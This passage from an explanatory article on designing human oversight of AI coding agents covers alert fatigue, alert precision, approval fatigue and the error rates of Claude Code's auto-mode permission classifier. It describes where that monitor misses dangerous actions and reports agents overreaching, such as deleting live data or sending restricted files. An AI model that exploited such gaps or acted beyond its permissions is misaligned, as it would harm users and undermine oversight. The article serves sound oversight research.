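If a check takes 170 seconds and a missed error takes an hour to repair, checking saves time when the chance of an error is above 4.7%. No check seems worthwhile at the overall error rate of 3%, but the separate figures suggest checking every tax change and little else. Checking all 14 tax changes would take 40 minutes and save three hours of repairs if the developer found all three errors.

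Developers already try to keep such records in their heads. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that knowing what the agent usually gets right and wrong helped them guide it. A display can keep the record more accurately, but it should show the counts as well as the percentage. With three errors in 14 attempts, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 50%. The figures should also come from work that somebody has checked, including some chosen at random. Otherwise, undetected errors count as successes, and the display overstates the agent's reliability just as an overconfident developer would. The display should start a new record when the agent's underlying model is updated, because the old record may no longer apply.

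The case for this kind of display is partly inferred from the 1993 experiment, in which people monitored better when the system's reliability varied. A designer can reveal variation that already exists without making the agent more erratic. It remains to be tested whether people who oversee agents would respond as the participants did.

Giving people some of the work back has more direct support. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that intermittently returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. For a developer, this could mean working out the expected tax on a sample invoice before seeing the agent's figure. This exercise uses up some of the attention budget, so it makes most sense for work where mistakes would be serious and the agent's answer is hard to judge on its own. Regular practice may also slow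 the loss of skill through disuse.

Other features mainly reassure the overseer. In the invoice example, a green tick beside "all tests passed" would have given the developer another reason not to look. "All tests passed, one test changed" takes barely longer to read and points to the problem. A fluent summary can also raise the overseer's confidence without providing a new way to check the work.

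One developer in the interviews gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers were similar. How much confidence that agreement justifies depends on whether the agents tend to make the same errors. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. If they have the same weaknesses, both could be wrong nearly 10% of the time, often with the same answer. A display that reports agreement should also report how often the agents have agreed on a wrong answer.

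After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in the vehicle and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. Monitoring gaze suits that job because looking at the road is most of the check. It would be less useful for code review, because a developer can read every line of code in an unfamiliar language and still miss errors.

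## Alert fatigue and the design of alerts

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms, but delaying the braking was a dangerous way to avoid them. People who receive many alerts that need no action tend to respond to later ones more slowly, less often or less carefully. Researchers call this alert fatigue. It comes from distrusting warnings about an agent, and the same person can also become complacent by trusting the agent too much.

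### Why ignoring an alert is not always a mistake

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound alarms and software warns doctors about risky prescriptions. Studies of prescribing software usually report the override rate, which is the share of alerts that doctors dismiss. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined studies of drug interaction warnings. The average override rate was 79.8%, and individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

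Many of these overrides are correct. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital dismissed 88.2% of 38,409 warnings that the software classed as very severe. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One pair of blood-thinning drugs accounted for about half of all the warnings.

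In other hospitals, doctors dismissed warnings they should have followed. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%. The type of warning also matters. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reviewers judged at least 63% of overrides appropriate in every study of drug allergy warnings, but the figure for drug interaction warnings ranged from 0% to 95%.

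A high override rate can therefore mean that the software sends too many unnecessary alerts, that people ignore necessary ones, or both. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure yet, and it requires someone to judge whether each response was appropriate.

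A designer could use the planted errors described earlier to test for alert fatigue in developers who oversee agents. If a developer responds correctly to nine in ten alerts about planted errors in the first month and six in ten in the third, with the same workload and the same kinds of error, alert fatigue is a likely cause. Asking developers whether they feel fatigued would be less reliable. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff reported little fatigue because their alerts were so poor that they had stopped relying on them.

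### Too many alerts, false alerts and repeats

Alert fatigue has several possible causes, which need different remedies. Suppose the developer's display sends an alert for each of 12 edited files. Even if every edit deserves a look, 12 alerts may be too many, and the remedy is to group them. If most of the edits are harmless, the display needs a better way to detect bad ones. If an alert returns every time the agent runs a test the developer has already checked, the display needs to keep track of what the developer knows.

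Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate some of these causes. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 330,000 drug warnings sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The reminders recommended care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. For each additional reminder clinicians received per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. For each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year, they were 10% less likely to accept a reminder.

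The number of patients and visits made no detectable difference. This suggests the alerts themselves matter more than how busy people are, although the researchers could not measure time pressure or interruptions.

Ancker and colleagues also found little sign that a reminder loses its effect as people get used to it. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one had acceptance that peaked early and then declined. That reminder recommended flu vaccination, so acceptance may have fallen because patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to settle the question, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

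Clinicians who had dismissed a drug warning once dismissed 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. Many of those decisions may have been right, so the clinicians may still have been reading the warnings. But repeating a warning when nothing has changed adds little. If the developer has approved the agent's change to a test, the display should raise it again only if the agent changes the test further or new information makes the approval doubtful.

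The study could not fully separate repeated alerts from false ones. The researchers had no practical way to judge more than a million alerts individually, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. They also compared clinicians without experimentally changing the alerts anyone received.

### Alarm counts in intensive care

Hospital monitors show how quickly unnecessary alerts can accumulate. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients that month. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two such patients would hear about 16 an hour.

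Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% to be false. The false-alarm rate varied from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping effectively, to 97% for one type of slow heartbeat.

Even when an alarm was correct, the patient often needed no treatment. Excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, 168 alarms correctly reported ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. An alert about an agent can also be accurate but unnecessary. If the agent changed a test because the tax rate really had changed, an alert about the edit is accurate, but the developer has nothing to correct.

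A few patients produced a large share of the alarms, and one patient accounted for 45% of the alarms that the nurses checked. The monitor kept missing this patient's heartbeats because the signal was weak in most channels, although another channel showed them clearly. The overall false-alarm figure is therefore a poor guide to the false alarms a typical patient would produce.

Another patient's heart rate stayed at about 130 to 135 beats per minute, just above the alarm limit of 130, and nobody adjusted the limit. The monitor also kept reporting an irregular rhythm that the patient had all the time. Together with other alarms, these averaged 211 an hour for six days. If an agent display sends too many alerts, its designer should first look for individual sources like these, because fixing one may help more than making every alert less sensitive.

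Drew and colleagues did not measure how nurses responded, so their counts show only conditions that could cause alert fatigue. They mention a patient who died in 2010 after repeated alarms for a low heart rate. None of the staff working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### Alarm limits in process plants

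Chemical plants and refineries set numerical limits on how many alarms an operator should receive. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), published by a chemical engineering body, collects these limits from industry standards:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
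| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The target for the average alarm rate is based on an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, act on it and see the plant recover.

A nurse with two of the patients in Drew and colleagues' study would receive about 2.6 audible alarms every ten minutes, which is poor by this standard. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, describes a gas plant in Australia where explosions killed two people in 1998. The plant had 300 to 400 alarms a day, and operators routinely ignored them. If one operator received them all, that would be two or three every ten minutes. One incident set off 8,500 alarms at about 12 a minute, which is 12 times the rate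 that defines a flood.

A good average can hide such floods. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when operators need them most. Agents can produce similar floods. If a shared database stops working, three agents may each report failed commands, failed tests and missed deadlines within a minute. The display should group these reports under the probable cause, because the developer needs to fix only the database.

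Industrial plants limit how many alarms can be marked urgent. The target is roughly 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If an agent display marks half of its alerts as critical, the overseer has to work out which ones really are.

The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust its limits, and for overseers of agents the adjustment could be large. The developer with three agents handles 54 events an hour, or nine every ten minutes, but most are permission requests that take five seconds to read and answer. Calculating a limit from the attention budget makes more sense. If an alert takes 170 seconds to investigate, including switching, and the developer can spare ten minutes an hour, the limit is about three alerts an hour.

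Guidance for industrial plants is easier to transfer where it defines what an alarm is for. An alarm should indicate a problem that requires action. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator (HSE), adds that operators need time to carry out a defined response before the situation gets worse. If a designer can't name the action an alert calls for, the information belongs in the log. Plants also let operators "shelve" a troublesome alarm, which hides it for a limited time. Similarly, a developer could silence alerts about a known fault for an hour without the risk of forgetting to turn them back on.

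### How to calculate alert precision

Alert precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. It depends on the base rate *p*, the miss rate *m* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

precision = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The numerator is the share of all actions that are problems and trigger an alert. The denominator adds the share that are sound but trigger one. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, precision is 8/107, or about 7%.

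In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the classifier behind auto mode, Claude Code's automated permission check. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. It flagged 8.5% of safe actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage reasons about each flagged action and makes the final decision. With both stages, the classifier blocked 0.4% of safe actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones.

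Anthropic did not report how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 actions would produce these results:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous actions flagged | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| Safe actions flagged | 8,492 | 400 |
| Alert precision | 1.1% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alerts, but also 11% of the correct ones. Someone who could investigate three alerts an hour would find a real problem about every 30 hours with the first stage alone and about every two hours with both.

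These figures depend on the assumed base rate. If one action in 100 were dangerous, precision would be 10% for the first stage alone and 68% for both stages together. If one in 10,000 were dangerous, those figures would be 0.1% and 2%. A designer therefore can't judge an alert system from its error rates alone, and also has to estimate how common the problem is among the actions the system will check.

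The miss rate affects precision less. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions by agents its employees were using, but it had only 52 real examples of dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Across that range, precision would stay between 15% and 18%.

### Whether fewer false alarms justify more misses

In the table, adding the second stage avoids roughly 8,100 false alerts but lets about ten more dangerous actions through, which is about 780 false alerts avoided for each additional miss. If a person needed 30 seconds to check each false alert, catching one more dangerous action would take six and a half hours. Deleting a shop's customer database could easily do more harm than losing that much time, so the first stage alone seems better for the most serious actions.

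But this calculation assumes that the developer is equally careful in both cases. The first stage alone flags 93 dangerous actions and both stages together flag 83, so the first stage loses its advantage if its extra false alerts make the developer just 11% less likely to recognise a real one. Ancker and colleagues suggest that people may match how often they respond to alerts to how often responding is useful. If the developer did this exactly and chose which alerts to check at random, they would catch about one dangerous action with the first stage alone and 14 with both. Real overseers would probably do better, because they can often tell from a few words which alerts deserve attention.

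In Claude Code, the first stage's alerts go to the second stage, not to a person. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. The user becomes involved after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The 17% in the table therefore doesn't measure how often these escalations point to a real problem, and Anthropic has not published that figure.

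This arrangement uses a model's time to save a person's attention, which is sensible when a detector raises many false alarms. Its weakness is that an action that gets past the classifier produces no alert. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In such cases, a display could show the user a short question, such as "Did you mean to allow this?", which the user can usually answer faster and more reliably than a classifier.

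### Newer error rates

In further results that Anthropic published in August 2026, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands planted in an experiment, or 89%. Apollo Research also tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and Anthropic used the findings to improve it. Its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate for ordinary use, since the attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

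Neither result replaces the March figures, because the tests used different kinds of dangerous action. A classifier can miss fewer dangerous actions by blocking more actions overall, and Anthropic did not publish a new false-alarm rate, so the classifier's current precision is unknown.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a different test with much worse results. Its 128 scenarios covered tasks such as deleting old branches and cancelling jobs, and varied in how clearly the user stated the request, how much an action could affect and how risky it was. The classifier let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and stopped 19.8% of the acceptable ones.

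Part of the gap comes from what each test counted. Auto mode allows some actions without running the classifier, such as edits to files inside the project, and 93 of the 253 actions in this test were allowed that way. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, the miss rate was still 70%. The scenarios may also have been harder than the 52 cases from Anthropic's staff. Another AI model did much of the labelling, with human checks.

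The same test shows why precision measured in a test may not hold in ordinary work. Auto mode stopped 49 actions, 27 of which were dangerous, so its precision was 55%. But more than half of all actions in the test were dangerous. If only one action in 1,000 were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 0.1%.

### When an alert should interrupt

An alert can be correct and still come at a bad time. In 1999, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his colleagues proposed that a system should weigh the cost of interrupting someone against the cost of waiting. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, cite this work as an early example of software that takes account of its users' attention. The rule is to interrupt when the expected cost of delay exceeds the cost of interruption. A simple version is to interrupt now if

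*q* × *h* × *w* > *i*

where *q* is the probability that the alert is real, *h* is the harm that a real problem causes per minute, *w* is the number of minutes until the person would look anyway, and *i* is the extra cost of looking now. The time needed to read the alert doesn't count if the person will have to read it sooner or later.

Suppose an agent is issuing the shop's invoices and an alert suggests that the tax is wrong. If the alert is real, each minute of delay would add 3.3 minutes of repairs, so waiting ten minutes for the developer to finish another task would add 33 minutes. Interrupting the developer would take 40 seconds, for switching to the invoices and back.

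If 17% of such alerts are real, the expected loss from waiting is 5.7 minutes, and the display should interrupt. If only 1.1% are real, the expected loss is 22 seconds, and the alert should wait. The threshold for interrupting is a precision of 2%. A detector with many false alarms can therefore still be useful if its alerts wait for a natural break.

Some problems do their damage all at once. If an agent deletes a database, an alert that arrives afterwards can only help with recovery. If the system holds the action until somebody decides whether to allow it, the display can delay the alert until the overseer is between tasks, unless other work depends on that agent.

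The rule is hard to apply because a display can rarely detect what a person is doing or predict when they will next be free. Even the moment when a person opens something can be a bad time for an alert. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another purpose. One participant said doctors would welcome a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because they spend so much time thinking about whether the results have arrived. A developer might likewise welcome one message when all three agents have finished.

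The rule also treats each interruption separately. If a false alert makes the developer less likely to read the next one, that later harm should be added to *i*. Nobody has a reliable estimate of it. A designer can either leave it out, which amounts to assuming it is zero, or guess a value and test how much the results depend on it.

### A display that learns when to highlight

In *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, Thorsten Klößner and colleagues let a program learn when an alert does more good than harm. The program controls the highlights on a screen that shows four drones with eight attributes each, such as battery level, wind speed and whether a rotor is working. It tracks all 32 values and what a simulated user believes each one to be.

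At every step, the drones' values change and the program chooses which icons to highlight. A model of gaze predicts where the user might look, and the simulation picks one icon according to those probabilities. The user's belief about that icon becomes correct, while beliefs about the other 31 stay as they were and may become outdated. The program then receives a reward:

reward = −(sum of *w* × |actual value − believed value|) − *H* × (number of highlights)

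The first part penalises wrong beliefs, and the weight *w* reflects each attribute's importance. A rotor has a weight of 100, and the distance to a drone's destination has a weight of 1. The second part applies a fixed penalty *H* to every highlight, to represent the attention it uses and its contribution to alarm fatigue. The program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward.

The researchers set *H*, the penalty for each step of highlighting, at 500. A rotor is recorded as 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't, so the penalty for a wrong belief about it is 100 per step. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, one step of highlighting is therefore worthwhile only if it spares the user more than five steps of being wrong. If the user would probably look at the rotor soon anyway, the program does better not to highlight it. Horvitz's rule requires the same comparison, but this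 program can also account for how one highlight affects what the user sees later.

In the researchers' example, one drone enters a dangerous wind just as its failed rotor starts working again. The program highlights the rotor. The simulated user looks first at the wind speed and then at the rotor, and the program removes the highlight. The wind is still dangerous, but the program never highlights it because the user has already seen it. A fixed rule that highlights every critical value for five seconds would have drawn attention to the wind unnecessarily.

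The researchers describe this as a preliminary, qualitative result. They report no measured advantage over a fixed rule and have not tested the program with people. The program sometimes failed to highlight a value when doing so would probably have helped. Its behaviour depends strongly on the penalty and the gaze model. If the gaze model's estimate of how often a highlight attracts the eye is too low, the program learns not to use highlights.

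The simulated user also understands and remembers everything it looks at. That assumption may be accurate enough for a rotor that is either on or off, but not for a changed test, which takes more than a glance to judge. A display for agents that relied on it would stop warning the developer too soon. The display could instead treat an alert as settled only when the developer has made a decision about it.

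### Alerts that leave out what people already know

Das and colleagues tested a related idea with 114 people. Each person watched 20 scenes of about 17 seconds, each showing four drones with six changing values per drone. In each scene, three or four values became critical, and participants had to click on them. A voice gave alerts, but no colours or highlights marked the problems. Before each scene, a briefing described either most of the coming problems or only a few.

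For 56 participants, the voice described each problem in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time, and then it only beeped. The other 58 heard alerts from a planner that took the briefing into account. If a participant already expected drone 3's battery to fail, the planner could say "battery low" without the drone's number. It used the saved time for problems the participant did not expect.

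Participants with the planner caught more problems, mainly when they had been given little information in advance:

| Briefing | Full alerts | Planner | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Few of the problems | 74.5% | 86.0% | 11.5 |
| Most of the problems | 82.4% | 85.7% | 3.3 |
| All scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% | 7.3 |

The 3.3-point difference could be due to chance. The overall gain came from people getting better at telling real problems from false ones, with no reliable change in how readily they clicked. With little briefing, participants also responded about half a second sooner.

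People understood the shortened alerts well. Their first click afterwards was correct 92.7% of the time, compared with the 29% expected from the words alone. By the end of a scene, they had found a correct problem after 95.3% of shortened alerts and 97.9% of full ones. They took 0.6 seconds longer to respond after a shortened alert ended, but the alert itself was more than a second shorter, so they still responded sooner.

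The planner's choice of problems may explain more of the gain than its wording. It gave alerts about 94% of the problems that the briefing had left out, compared with 38% for the system that gave full alerts. It also covered 83% of the problems that arose late in a scene, while the full-alert system had run out of time and covered none. Participants caught 89.5% of these late problems with the planner and 47.3% without it. The planner spoke only slightly more messages across the 20 scenes, 49 compared with 40 for the full-alert system.

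A system that used full sentences but started with the unexpected problems might have achieved much of the same gain. The experiment did not test such a system, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of shorter wording. Some shortened alerts also referred to several problems at once, which saved more time. The result is good evidence for using alerts to tell people what they don't know, but weaker evidence for making each alert less specific.

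Participants rated the planner helpful in 93% of scenes, compared with 84% for the full alerts, and did not find the task measurably more demanding. But their understanding of a scene after it ended was no more accurate overall. That could be a problem for an overseer who has to explain an agent's work to a colleague or resume it the next day. One participant complained that partial answers slowed them down.

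The planner had an exact record of what each person had been told, because the researchers controlled the briefings. A real display for agents would have to infer what the developer knows from what they have opened, answered or written, and someone may open a file without noticing the line that matters. If the display wrongly infers that the developer knows the agent changed a tax test, leaving out the alert could hide the error. A safer design would move the alert down the list, shorten it to "tax test changed again" and let the developer open the full details.

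## Approval prompts that people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the habit of granting permission requests without reading them, after many that were routine. It has much the same cause as alert fatigue, since people learn that most messages need no thought. But a developer can ignore an alert and the agent carries on, whereas a permission request stops the agent until somebody answers, so people with approval fatigue give permission instead of doing nothing.

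Approving a request is the quickest way to get the agent working again. After a refusal, the agent has to find another route, which may lead to another request, and the developer may have to explain what they wanted instead. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One said that answering requests defeated the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Approval fatigue also makes the log misleading, because it doesn't show whether someone considered a request carefully or approved it without reading it.

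### What 1,053 testers approved

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of whether people catch a dangerous request among routine ones. It paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

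The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reported how often one side blocked a command that the other allowed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
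| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the check could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Asking a person about every action would therefore have stopped about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the missed commands were also harder for people to recognise.

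Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between short and long sessions. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Someone who approves everything within a second gets through more prompts than someone who reads them, and is more likely to have passed 50 when the dangerous command arrives. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the command or how many testers were in each group. Randomly assigning people to see the command as their fifth or fifty-fifth prompt would distinguish fatigue from these differences between testers.

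Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, it can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of the testers who saw the command early also approved it. Some may have brought the habit from their own work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer whose shop's customer database was at stake would probably read more carefully than testers who had no project of their own to lose. But people often try harder than usual when they know someone is evaluating them. The rate at which developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

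Anthropic also did not publish how many harmless requests the testers refused, so the published results can't show how well they distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused only dangerous requests would approve 99.9%. At that rate, users who approve 97% refuse about 30 requests for every dangerous one, so most of their refusals must have other reasons, such as an agent heading in the wrong direction. Anthropic had reported a 93% approval rate in March. The rise could mean that people were reading less or that agents were making more sensible requests.

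Many people change their settings to avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, so the agent could do almost anything by writing a program itself. About 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found similar Python rules among a sizable minority of users in its own internal traffic.

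After the interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About 77% said they checked more closely when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If people really do this, their overall approval rate is a poor measure of how they treat the requests that matter. But the 1,053 testers should then have done better, since their command was both unexpected and clearly dangerous.

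In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the overall figure was almost as high, at 61%. Reading code and reading requests seem to be separate habits, so a manager can't infer from thorough code reviews that the same people read what they approve.

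Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more unread approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. These are associations in a volunteer sample, and people who approve freely may run into more incidents. Still, the findings give little reason to expect that warning people about approval fatigue would fix it.

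### Why users reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. They may read plans more closely, but plans also give them more to disagree with. Rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to revise it before work begins. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task and 54% when it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky command. A plan shows misunderstandings and bad approaches directly. People who ask for a plan have also chosen to review one, whereas permission requests appear without being asked for.

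Part of the gap could come from the number of decisions, since a task may have one plan and dozens of requests. But an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that fewer prompts are not enough. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. People who decided on all 18 actions blocked about 60% of the overreach. In a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the person, and people blocked 54% of the overreach.

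A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They answered 10.9 prompts on average and blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two-thirds of the time. However, 18 short prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment can't show what happens when a developer goes from hundreds of prompts to a handful. Yan also recruited some of the third group later than the others.

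Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers even though most of their seven actions were far less harmful than a dangerous command. One likely reason is that every prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. Another is that more than a third of the actions were overreach, so people had good reason to keep reading the prompts.

Coding agents usually show the command itself in the approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. A request to run a setup script can be three words long and look routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

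*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a better approval prompt helps. In one example, a user wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent asks to send a file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains individual invoice rows, which the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

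The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four designs. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
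| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last design quoted the user's restriction and stated that the file contained raw invoice rows. The person still had to decide whether sending the file would break the restriction. Unsafe approvals fell by more than half compared with the bare prompt, while approvals of safe requests fell by about six percentage points. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from combining them in one statement could be due to chance.

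This is good evidence that people judge requests better when they can compare an action with what they asked for. It is weaker evidence about fatigue, because each session lasted only about 20 minutes and half of the requests were unsafe. People who expect only routine requests might skip the combined statement too.

A useful prompt also takes longer to read. The developer with three agents answers 36 permission requests an hour at five seconds each. At 33 seconds each, they would take 20 minutes instead of three, and utilisation would rise from 95% to 123%. If an automated check left only three requests an hour, utilisation would fall to 74% even at 33 seconds each. Reducing the number of prompts is therefore worthwhile mainly because it leaves time to read the rest.

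Grouping actions into larger decisions is another way to reduce the number of prompts. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps with confirming it only at the end. The 48 participants finished tasks 13.5% faster with intermediate checks, and 81% preferred them. An agent could similarly present one decision for each stage of a task, such as "change the tax function and its tests", instead of asking about every command. The developer could then reject the approach as well as the next step, though the agent would still need to tell them if it departed from the approach they approved.

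### From asking people to automated checking

Auto mode replaced manual approval as the default on several paid plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in default on every plan for sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Users can still switch back to approving actions by hand.

The case for the change rests partly on the experiment with testers and partly on what people do when prompts annoy them. People bypass the approval system from the start in a quarter of sessions, so it protects nobody in those sessions. An automated check also lets agents work longer without interruption. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

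Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These were real projects, which answers one objection to the experiment. But users had chosen their own settings, and people may choose manual approval when they work on live systems, where serious harm is more likely. The percentages also depend on what gets flagged. If the safety systems flagged more mild cases in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower even if serious harm were just as common overall.

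Automated checking can take decisions away from users who want to make them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to frequent prompts was often a model that reviewed requests with little or no user control. Claude Code does let users add their own rules about what to block, allow or ask about. But Yan's experiment suggests that many people would choose "ask" in most cases, which would bring the prompts back.

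### Where a person should still decide

When Anthropic announced auto mode as the new default, it still advised people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that run a live service). In its March article, Anthropic had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. Its current documentation suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

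Some companies that use auto mode similarly keep human review for certain actions. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and verifies each of the agent's actions. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, personally checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. At Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. In all three cases, a mistake could cause harm that is hard to undo or that affects someone else, and a person may want to take responsibility for such decisions even if a model makes fewer mistakes.

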